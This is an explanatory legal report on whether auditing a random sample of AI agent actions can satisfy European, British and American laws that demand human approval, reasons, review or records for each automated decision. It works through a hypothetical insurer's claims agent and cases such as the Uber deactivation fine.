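# Can auditing a sample of AI actions satisfy laws that require accountability for each decision?

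## What do accountability for each decision and sampled auditing mean?

Per-decision accountability is the demand that people answer for each decision of a certain kind. Someone must review it, explain it, reopen it when the affected person objects, or at least be on record as responsible for it. Sampled auditing is a method from accounting in which an auditor checks a randomly chosen share of items and infers from it how the rest went. AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement, act far too often for anyone to read every action, so developers and safety researchers propose that people check a random sample of an agent's actions, or only those that an automated monitor flags. Some laws, however, refer to each decision, and a sample leaves most decisions unread.

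### AI agents and the volume of their actions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, changing records or running code, as well as answering questions. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes the usual design, in which a language model breaks a goal into smaller tasks, draws on stored information, and uses software interfaces to reach outside websites and programs. An agent can run a phishing campaign that a chatbot could only explain. The basic unit of an agent's activity is the tool call. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a study of control software for agents, defines a tool call as the name of a tool, such as "send e-mail", together with the details the tool needs.

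The EU's AI Act doesn't define an agent. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) define one by a list of functions, which include carrying out intermediate steps without human approval for each. They allow for a range, from systems that require confirmation for every action to systems that require none. Commercial incentives favor systems that require less confirmation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that close oversight is costly and can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works without supervision.

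*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by the company's customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, and one of the company's two explanations is that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks users to approve each action. Newer users turned this off entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still watching its work even as they approved fewer actions individually.

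These figures need some care because Claude did the classifying and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. Also, "in the loop in some way" is a much weaker standard than a person reading each call.

Legal and governance writers put the problem more strongly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" once an agent plans and acts across a long task. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) borrows a management term, arguing that the speed and volume of agents' actions exceed the legally responsible human's "span of control", the amount of activity one person can really supervise. The strain already exists with one agent and becomes acute with many. "Impossible" seems too strong, given that Claude Code asks for this kind of approval by default. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a claim that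 is easier to defend, that requiring a human to review every decision would make the technology extremely slow.

Incomplete supervision was a problem before AI agents, but they make it much larger. Kolt notes that complete monitoring is rarely possible with human agents either, so employers rely on periodic performance reviews and companies on financial audits.

### Four demands

"Accountability for each decision" can mean at least four things, and a rule may contain one of them without the others.

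One is approval, where a person considers the decision before it takes effect and can stop it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, points toward approval because it prohibits in principle certain weighty decisions based solely on automated processing. Full approval requires meaningful human involvement, which means the person has the authority, knowledge and time to change the outcome, so a clerk who clicks "confirm" four hundred times an hour does not meet the requirement.

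Accountability for each decision can also mean giving reasons, so that the person affected learns why the decision went as it did. A German case shows how this can fail. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores people's creditworthiness. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and broadly outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its contractual partners made the actual decisions. The German court saw a gap in legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score without knowing the factors and weights behind it.

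Review on request happens after a decision has been made. Where the GDPR permits a solely automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. According to *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, organisations whose AI agents make decisions about people need to consider how those people can contest the decisions and how a human can intervene effectively. The workload depends on how many people object, which may be few, but every decision has to remain open to review because nobody knows in advance who will object.

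The record must identify what happened and who answers for it. The software in *No Decision Without a Record* writes an entry for each decision on a tool call, with the input, the result of every rule, the version of the policy and a unique identifier. Such an entry makes it possible to reconstruct the event, but accountability also requires a link to a responsible person or organisation. The ICO states that an organisation remains responsible for how it processes personal data when it uses an agent.

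The four require very different amounts of human work. Software can write a million records a month unattended, but a million approvals would require people to make a million judgments. The sections that follow therefore test sampling separately against approval, reasons, review on request and the record, rather than against "accountability" as a whole.

### Actions and decisions

Laws of this kind apply to decisions, while an agent's log contains actions. The two do not match one to one.

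Nannini and colleagues describe a customer service agent that receives a query, searches a knowledge base, retrieves the customer's order history, writes a reply, and then may issue a refund or pass the case on. It takes five or six actions to reach one outcome for one customer. Most of these actions are not decisions in law, since looking up an order, for example, changes nothing for the customer. However, the same kind of agent is high-risk under the AI Act if a company builds it into decisions on credit or insurance.

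*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) breaks Article 22 into four conditions: there is a decision, it has only one basis, that basis is automated data processing, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A ruling on a pension has legal effects, and a bank's automatic refusal of credit has similarly significant ones.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has read the word broadly. In OQ's case, the CJEU (2023) held that SCHUFA's score was a decision where the lender draws strongly on it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. So a preparatory step can legally be the decision, even when a company other than the lender takes it.

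The court's reasoning is hard to apply to agents that act in many steps. Suppose an agent gives an insurance claim a fraud score at its third step and sends the refusal at its ninth. Under that reasoning, the third step may be the legally relevant one, even though it looks like a routine calculation in the log. The type of action is also a poor guide to how much oversight a step needs. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* lists sending an email as a basic task that needs less oversight, while Anthropic uses emailing a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Either can be right, depending on what the email contains.

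The mismatch also affects what an audit covers. The audit rate is the share of all actions that someone checks, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how the auditor draws the sample. If an agent settles a claim in 40 actions and an auditor reads 1% of all actions at random, the auditor has about a one in three chance of reading at least one of the 40. The auditor has practically no chance of reading all 40, which is what following the decision from start to finish would require. If the auditor samples whole claims instead, they read 1% of claims in full and none of the rest. Anthropic ran into a version of this difficulty in its own study, where it could analyse individual tool calls from its customers' agents but could not reconstruct the longer sequences they belonged to.

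### Ways of checking

The most demanding arrangement is review of everything by people. Claude Code's default setting is an example on a small scale.

Automated monitoring also covers every action, but a program does the checking rather than a person. OpenAI has deployed a monitoring system built on its GPT-5.4 model, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. The ICO doubts whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and expects that they may need supervisor agents. Kolt warns that monitoring agents are open to the same risks as the agents they monitor. However well a monitoring program performs, it does not satisfy a rule that requires a person to do the monitoring.

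Accounting has the most developed rules for random sampling. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to "less than 100 percent of the items" to evaluate some characteristic of the whole class. In the standard's own example, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000, and projects $60,000 for all 1,000. Applying a sample's error rate to all the cases it was drawn from is called extrapolation. The projection does not identify which of the other 950 items are wrong.

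Two further rules in the standard also apply to agents. Every item should have a chance of being selected, and an auditor who samples only recorded items cannot find unrecorded ones. A sample of an agent's log therefore cannot reveal actions missing from the log. The PCAOB also tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify any sampling risk, such as one large enough to distort the accounts on its own. Financial auditing therefore uses sampling alongside individual examination.

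In triggered review, people check only the actions that a rule, a monitor or a complaint flags. In a simple example from the ICO, an agent may make purchases up to a set amount and must ask permission above it. The control software in *No Decision Without a Record* combines triggered review with automated monitoring. It checks every tool call against the organisation's rules, then allows it, denies it or requires a human's approval. How well triggered review works depends on the trigger. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that live monitoring of an agent needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, which is much harder than comparing a price with a limit.

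Regulators often use the term "spot-checking" for any review of only some decisions. How those decisions are selected matters, because a manager who reviews fifty files that look odd may well find more errors than one who reviews fifty chosen at random, but only the random sample supports inferences about the files that weren't reviewed.

All of these checks can in principle happen before an action or after it. Accountants and public auditors call the first kind "preventive" and the second "detective", and the US Government Accountability Office gives examples of both in its 2025 standards for internal control. Requiring approval for a payment is preventive, and reading last month's payments is detective. Sampling is nearly always detective, because holding back a random 1% of actions for approval would prevent harm only within that 1%. Kolt points out that monitoring in general identifies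 problems but does not by itself prevent them.

Sources disagree about how much the delay matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while they run, because reviewing outputs does not reliably catch errors and some errors are costly or irreversible. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible, which suggests that a later check could still lead to a repair in most cases. But the figure does not measure the consequences of the calls, and almost half of them came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. An insurer can reverse a wrongly closed claim by correcting one record, but the claimant may have gone without the money for months.

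### The example of the insurer

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to handle claims. The agent takes 1,000,000 actions a month, such as opening files, requesting documents, writing to customers and changing payment records. Twenty of these actions are harmful. In one, the agent refuses a valid claim, and in another, it sends a medical report to the wrong address. The refusal very likely counts as a decision under the law, but the misdirected report probably does not, even though it also harms the customer. Nobody at the insurer knows which actions are harmful or how many there are.

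The insurer's staff can read 10,000 actions a month. That is an audit rate of 1%, so reading every action would take a hundred times as many staff. They may choose actions at random, choose those that a monitor flags or customers complain about, or combine these methods. One action in 50,000 is harmful, and the probability that a random sample catches any harmful actions needs separate treatment.

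## What do European and British laws demand of each automated decision?

The European Union and Britain shared one rule on automated decisions, Article 22 of the GDPR, until 5 February 2026, when Britain replaced its version with a more permissive set of articles. Both laws impose duties for each significant decision about a person, and neither specifies a share of decisions that would be sufficient to check.

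### The rule and its exceptions

Article 22 is worded as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but the CJEU held in OQ's case that it prohibits such decisions in principle. A company can therefore break the law even if the person affected never objects.

There are three exceptions. A company may leave a decision to software if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. German tax law, for example, authorises fully automated tax assessments. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still offer human intervention, a chance to be heard and a way to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards of its own. A company may use sensitive data, such as health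 records, in an automated decision only with explicit consent or on the basis of a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The contract exception matters most for AI agents, because a company may try to justify automation by the volume of work. The EU's data protection authorities accepted in their joint guidelines of 2018 that this argument can succeed. In their example, a company receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically find suitable candidates unless software first sifts out the irrelevant ones. The authorities also warned that a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's result without influencing it.

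A company must therefore either involve a person in the decision or rely on an exception. Sampling does neither, because if staff read 1% of decisions, the other 99% still need an exception. If the company has one, it does not need the sample to make those decisions lawful.

### Scores and explanations

The CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's credit score can itself be a decision, which closed the gap in protection that the German court had seen. The ruling also affects the stage at which human review has to happen. A bank employee could look at every loan application, and the score would still be an automated decision if the employee nearly always followed it, as people who review software's output often do. Similarly, a person who signs the insurer's refusal letters may come too late if the agent's fraud score has already determined the refusal.

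In February 2025 the same court decided what explanation people can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access to one's data, entitles such a customer to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the particular result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

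A company can no longer withhold information simply by claiming it is a trade secret, as SCHUFA did when OQ first asked about her score. It must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in disclosure.

CK's case concerned one small contract, and the company could not have known in advance that this customer would ask for an explanation. A company therefore has to be able to reconstruct every decision. An insurer that kept full logs for only a random 1% of its AI agent's decisions could not properly answer most of the people who asked.

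### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, traces the case to a complaint that a French human rights association, La Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam.

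The Dutch authority classified two groups of Uber's account deactivations as solely automated: temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. According to the CNIL, the Dutch authority found no human intervention in the decision-making. The effect on drivers was significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn anything through Uber.

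Uber disputes much of this, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling. Uber said that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. It said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review. It also denied ever having automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. Uber said it would appeal the fine, which it called disproportionate, partly because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

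Whether a person took part in the permanent deactivations is a question of fact, and the appeal may change the answer. Uber's other arguments matter more for sampling. Uber argued that the suspensions were brief, but the authority counted temporary ones as decisions too. A driver's chance to dispute a suspension provides human intervention only afterwards, so it does not mean that a person took part in the original decision. The figure of 126 covers one ground in one year, while Sterling dates the incidents in the case to 2018 to 2022. Even a small number of drivers would bear only on the size of the fine, because Article 22 does not exempt automated decisions that affect few people.

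This makes it harder to defend an agent by citing its low error rate, because the rate describes the system as a whole and the driver who lost an account has a claim about one decision.

### The British articles

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the effects of its new guidance, describes the change as a move from a prohibition towards safeguards. Organisations may now take many solely automated decisions that the old rule prohibited.

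Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and it is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Under Article 22B, an organisation that bases a significant decision wholly or partly on sensitive data still needs the person's explicit consent, or else a contract or legal authorisation combined with a substantial public interest. It also may not justify automated decisions by relying on a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose that the law approves in advance so that the organisation need not weigh it against the interests of the people affected.

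The insurer could probably automate decisions on claims for stolen bicycles under the new British rules without much difficulty. But its agent also handles medical reports, and for claims that depend on someone's health, the insurer would have to meet one of the stricter conditions or involve a person in each decision.

Under the safeguards in Article 22C, an organisation must give people information about the decisions it has taken about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), the ICO reads the duty to inform as covering every solely automated significant decision. The information must be specific to the person's case, including which factors contributed and whether another company's data influenced the result, so a general privacy notice is not enough. In this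 respect the British rule requires more than the judgment in CK's case, which concerned a person who had asked for information.

Article 22D lets the government set details by regulation, including when human involvement counts as meaningful. Ministers could therefore change the legal status of spot-checks without a new Act of Parliament.

### The ICO's two reasons for rejecting spot-checks

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on these articles that comes closer to a direct answer than anything else from the regulators discussed here. The ICO concludes that spot-checking does not count as meaningful human involvement and, for a different reason, does not satisfy the right to human intervention.

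The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that a human reviewer should assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome, take the relevant data into account, and have the training and authority to change the result. Reviewers should apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. "Ad hoc spot-checking" is not enough because it leaves some decisions with no human involvement.

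The ICO's reasoning does not support reading "ad hoc" as leaving room for a well-designed random sample. Such a sample still leaves some decisions unchecked, as a manager's occasional checks do.

The ICO also requires meaningful human involvement to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the decision can still be changed. Most sampled auditing happens afterwards, so it does not supply meaningful involvement even for the decisions that the auditor reads. If staff check 1% of refusals before the letters go out, the rules on automated decisions may not apply to that 1%, but they still apply to the rest. The rules apply to all the refusals if staff check only after the letters have gone out.

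A person exercises the right to human intervention after learning about a decision. A spot-check does not satisfy this right because, as the ICO points out, the person does not start the check. Checking more decisions does not fix this problem.

Suppose the insurer's agent handles 25,000 claims a month, at 40 actions each, and refuses 2,000 of them. One hundred of the refused claimants ask for a human to look again. Staff who read a random 1% of the refusals will open 20 files, and on average only one will belong to someone who asked. If they raise the rate to 50%, they will still miss about half of the requests. Even if they read all 2,000, they would not have the claimants' own evidence, which the ICO expects a reviewer to consider. The insurer can satisfy this right by having staff review the hundred files of the claimants who asked, together with their evidence. Those files contain about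 4,000 actions, well within the 10,000 that staff can read in a month.

To be meaningfully involved in all 2,000 refusals, staff would have to read about 80,000 actions a month, eight times their capacity, before any letter went out. That is still far fewer than all 1,000,000 actions, because the law applies only to significant decisions, not to every step of the agent's work.

The ICO has not prohibited sampling. An organisation that spot-checks its automated decisions is still taking solely automated decisions, but British law often permits these if the organisation provides the safeguards, and it can add sampling for other purposes. The ICO tells organisations to monitor how often human reviewers change decisions after a challenge, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. Those figures cover only people who challenged a decision, whereas a random sample would also include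 people who were wrongly refused and did not challenge the decision. Sampling could also test whether the explanations the software sends out match how it reached its decisions.

Many organisations could still be unprepared for this distinction. The ICO cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. But only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO suggests that many classify their systems as "decision support" because a human is involved at some level. Under the draft's reasoning, a business that checks some outputs cannot classify the unchecked ones as human decisions.

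The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not final. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising, still called it "forthcoming" on 13 November. The final version may differ, and courts are free to disagree with it. The conclusion about involvement still looks fairly secure, because it follows closely from the wording of Article 22A, which refers to taking "a decision", not to running a system.

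### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the design and use of AI systems, and most of its oversight rules do not concern individual decisions. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context of use.

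None of this requires a person to look at each output. Sampling can help an overseer monitor the system and notice when it starts to fail, but it does not give the overseer the power to intervene. That power is of little use if the overseer only reads last month's log. An organisation that wants to rely on a sample under Article 14 therefore also needs someone who can stop the agent while it is running.

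The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a street camera. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's log must identify them. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A match that nobody acts on needs no confirmation, so the workload depends on how many matches the organisation wants to act on.

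The drafters required approval of each decision for one use, so they evidently knew how to write that requirement. It is hard to read the same duty into the rest of Article 14 because its wording is much looser.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system. It covers most of the kinds of system listed in Annex III, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply even when a human is meaningfully involved in the decision. A bank whose employee genuinely considers each loan would fall outside Article 22 but could still owe an explanation under Article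 86. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The insurer may fall outside both articles, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not list claims handling.

The EU has also postponed the Act's high-risk rules. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026), the Parliament and Council agreed on amendments to the Act on 7 May 2026, the Council adopted them on 29 June, and they entered into force on 27 July, just before the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments did not postpone Article 86, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the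 rules that define those systems were postponed, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

A separate reform, the Digital Omnibus, could change Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when companies may make them. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, criticises this as a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions. The Commission also proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

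The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, objected to part of this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text because it appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22. The Council's later draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), likewise restored the right not to be subject to such decisions, but kept the looser contract exception. It also kept human intervention, the hearing and the right to contest.

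On 21 October 2026 the member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists changes to several parts of the GDPR but mentions none to Article 22. This is weak evidence about Article 22's final wording, since a short news report can easily leave out such an amendment. The law has not changed yet. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations can begin, but it has not done so, and the file has drawn more than 1,000 amendments there (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

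If the June wording became law, more companies could let agents make decisions without a person involved, and there would be less pressure to approve decisions in advance. Companies' duties after a decision would change little, because they would still have to review it for each individual who asked.

### The rules side by side

The table uses the four demands set out earlier: approval, reasons, review on request and the record.

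| Rule | Demand it makes | Could a sample meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, prohibition | Approval, unless an exception applies | No. Decisions that nobody reads stay solely automated |
| GDPR Article 22, safeguards | Review on request | No. The person affected chooses the case |
| GDPR Article 15, after CK's case | Reasons on request, and in practice a record of every decision | No, though a sample can test whether the reasons are accurate |
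| UK Articles 22A and 22B | Approval where the restrictions rule out automation | No. Where automation is lawful, a sample is an optional addition |
| UK Article 22C | Reasons for every solely automated significant decision; review on request | No, though a sample can find errors that nobody challenged |
| AI Act Article 14, general rule | None of the four for each decision; people must be able to oversee the system | In part, if someone can also intervene while the system runs |
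| AI Act Article 14, biometric identification | Approval by two people, with a record of who they were | No, unless EU or national law waives the requirement |
| AI Act Article 86 | Reasons on request | No. Anyone entitled to an explanation may ask |

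## What do American laws demand of each automated decision?

Congress has not passed a general rule like Article 22 of the GDPR, and constitutional due process protects people only against government bodies, so a company's legal duties depend on the field and often on the state. From July 2027, a California employer that dismisses a worker mainly because of a software score must have a person corroborate the decision. A bank that refuses someone a loan must give reasons, but federal law does not require anyone at the bank to look at the application.

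### Dismissal and discipline in California

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 prohibits employers from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee (enacted text, reproduced by the bill tracker GovBuddy in *SB 947*, 2026). Such a system is software that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace a person's judgment. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026.

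An employer that relies "primarily" on the output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work, a manager's evaluations or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output for the decision if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

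Suppose warehouse software scores a packer as slow and recommends dismissal. The reviewer finds from the scanning records behind the score that the packer's scanner was broken for two days. The employer then can't use the score, even if the manager still trusts it. The reviewer can therefore veto the score, although the Act sets no standard for the reviewer's training, seniority or time for the review.

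The choice of evidence is a weakness, because a reviewer who looks only at the data that produced the score may confirm that the software calculated it correctly without learning whether it measures good work. An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it required an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer even where the output only assisted the decision. The final Act does not require corroboration from an employer that treats a score as one minor factor among several.

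The Act does not define "solely" or "primarily". The law firm Fisher Phillips had raised the same problem with a 2025 bill that the governor vetoed, writing in *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* that there was no clear guidance on how to distinguish the two terms. An employer can reduce the risk by having someone corroborate every dismissal in which a score played a serious part.

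Checking a sample of dismissals would not be enough. If an employer relied primarily on an automated system to dismiss an employee, it must send a written notice with the decision, stating that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output. An employer that checked 1% of such dismissals could not truthfully send that notice to the other 99% of dismissed employees. Employees can also request a description of their own data that the system used, so the employer needs a record for each case.

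Enforcement may be weaker than these duties suggest. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue, leaving the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to enforce the Act, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Legislators also replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped "deactivation" from the main duties, so the Act probably does not protect most ride-hailing drivers, the group whose blocked accounts led to the Dutch fine on Uber.

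On the other hand, once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the Act requires the employer to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the Act. The employer could not prove either by showing a low error rate across all dismissals.

### The presumption in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers more fields, including employment, education, housing, lending and public benefits. It applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027. Unlike SB 947, it does not prohibit a company from leaving a decision entirely to software. Its duties apply when an automated output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

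It is hard to prove that a score influenced a manager who also read the application and interviewed the candidate. The state's Attorney General addressed this with a presumption in rules adopted on 19 November 2026. Under the text quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a rank, score, classification or recommendation that software produces about a person is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the company reviewed it before or during that decision.

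The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the interviews and the review of work samples. A manager who hires the top name on the software's list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

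The relevant evidence includes whether the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and whether they had the time reasonably necessary for that review and the authority and expertise to carry it out. Evidence that the company reached a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

This is hard to supply from a sample. An audit of 1% of hiring decisions might show that managers usually interview candidates carefully, but not that a manager interviewed the candidate who is now complaining. The sample could be more useful for assessing inconsistency with the output, if decisions about other candidates count, because it would show how often managers depart from the score. A rate close to zero would suggest that they defer to it.

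In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the Attorney General should narrow the presumption to match the statute. The lenders' association AFSA (2026) objected to the August draft, pointing out that in high-volume lending the factor that decides a case independently of the score is often a fixed policy, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy. One of the draft's two standards was whether a human had analyzed the case independently, and a lender applying a fixed policy does not do this for each case.

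AFSA's description of lending is plausible, but a fixed policy can show only that the score made no difference, not that a person exercised judgment.

A company that fails to rebut the presumption must treat the tool as covered, though the failure itself does not break the law. The company must give notice that it uses the tool, and a public notice near the point of contact is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must send the person a plain description of the decision and of the tool's role in it. For at least three years after the decision, it must also keep the records needed to show that it complied.

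The person can then request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Staney reports that the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI may not assist in the review. A company therefore could not use a second agent to prepare its reviewers' work.

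For a company whose AI agent makes thousands of decisions a month, accepting these duties will often be cheaper than gathering evidence to rebut the presumption each time. Software can send the notices, and people need to review a case only when someone asks. The company may be able to refuse some requests under conditions specified in the adopted rules, as PYMNTS reports in *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The GDPR's right to human intervention has no comparable exception for commercial reasonableness.

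Colorado's law would do little for customers of the insurer with 1,000,000 agent actions a month, because it treats insurers as already compliant if they are subject to the state's separate insurance rules on algorithms. This exemption doesn't cover matters such as hiring their own staff.

The timetable is also uncertain. Staney wrote on 3 December that the adopted rules were not yet final, and that a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies generally get 60 days to correct fixable violations.

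California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but have a higher threshold. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only if a business uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Spot-checks would therefore not be enough to count as human involvement, as is also the case under the British draft guidance.

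The California regulations require covered businesses to let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools.

### Refusals of medical care

Health insurance has the strictest American rules on who must decide. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has prohibited health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity (whether the patient needs the treatment). Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that. They must consider the recommendation of the patient's own provider and the patient's medical history and "individual clinical circumstances".

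SB 1120 limits the software as well as the reviewer. A tool that assists with these decisions must use the patient's own clinical information where applicable, and may not rely solely on a group dataset. A prediction that most people recover from a hip operation in 16 days does not show that a particular patient has recovered.

Federal rules work similarly for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide coverage under Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. If a plan expects to refuse care wholly or partly as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional with expertise in the relevant field must first review the case. The plan must consider the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes.

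The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 how this applies to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility, but it may not end the care based on that prediction alone. It must reassess the patient's condition before it sends the notice of termination.

An audit result has the same limitation as the prediction. It describes refusals as a group, while these rules require a medical judgment about each patient before the refusal. Medicare does use samples to recover overpayments from doctors and hospitals, but those disputes are about money already paid.

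The Medicare Advantage rule limits the burden by requiring a professional's review only when the plan expects to refuse. This is a form of triggered review, with the proposed refusal as the trigger. Suppose all 2,000 of the insurer's monthly refusals concerned medical necessity and a doctor needed 15 minutes for each. The reviews would take 500 hours a month, the work of a little over three full-time doctors. The doctor has to consider the patient's medical information, which may be much shorter than the agent's log of 40 actions for every claim.

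Whether 15 minutes is realistic depends on the case, and neither set of rules specifies a minimum. Reporters found that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed refusals in bulk without opening the patients' files. Such a signature would not satisfy SB 1120, which requires the professional to review and consider the individual information.

In addition to the professional's decision in each case, SB 1120 requires insurers to periodically review their software's performance and outcomes and revise the software to make it more accurate and reliable. A random sample suits this review well, and it could include approvals as well as refusals.

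### Reasons for refusing credit

Credit law requires lenders to explain refusals but does not require a human reviewer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender may include the reasons in a notice of refusal or tell the applicant how to request them.

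Regulation B requires a lender to tell applicants the principal reasons for turning them down, such as insufficient income for the amount requested or too short a credit history. Saying that they failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, even if an applicant would not see why a factor matters.

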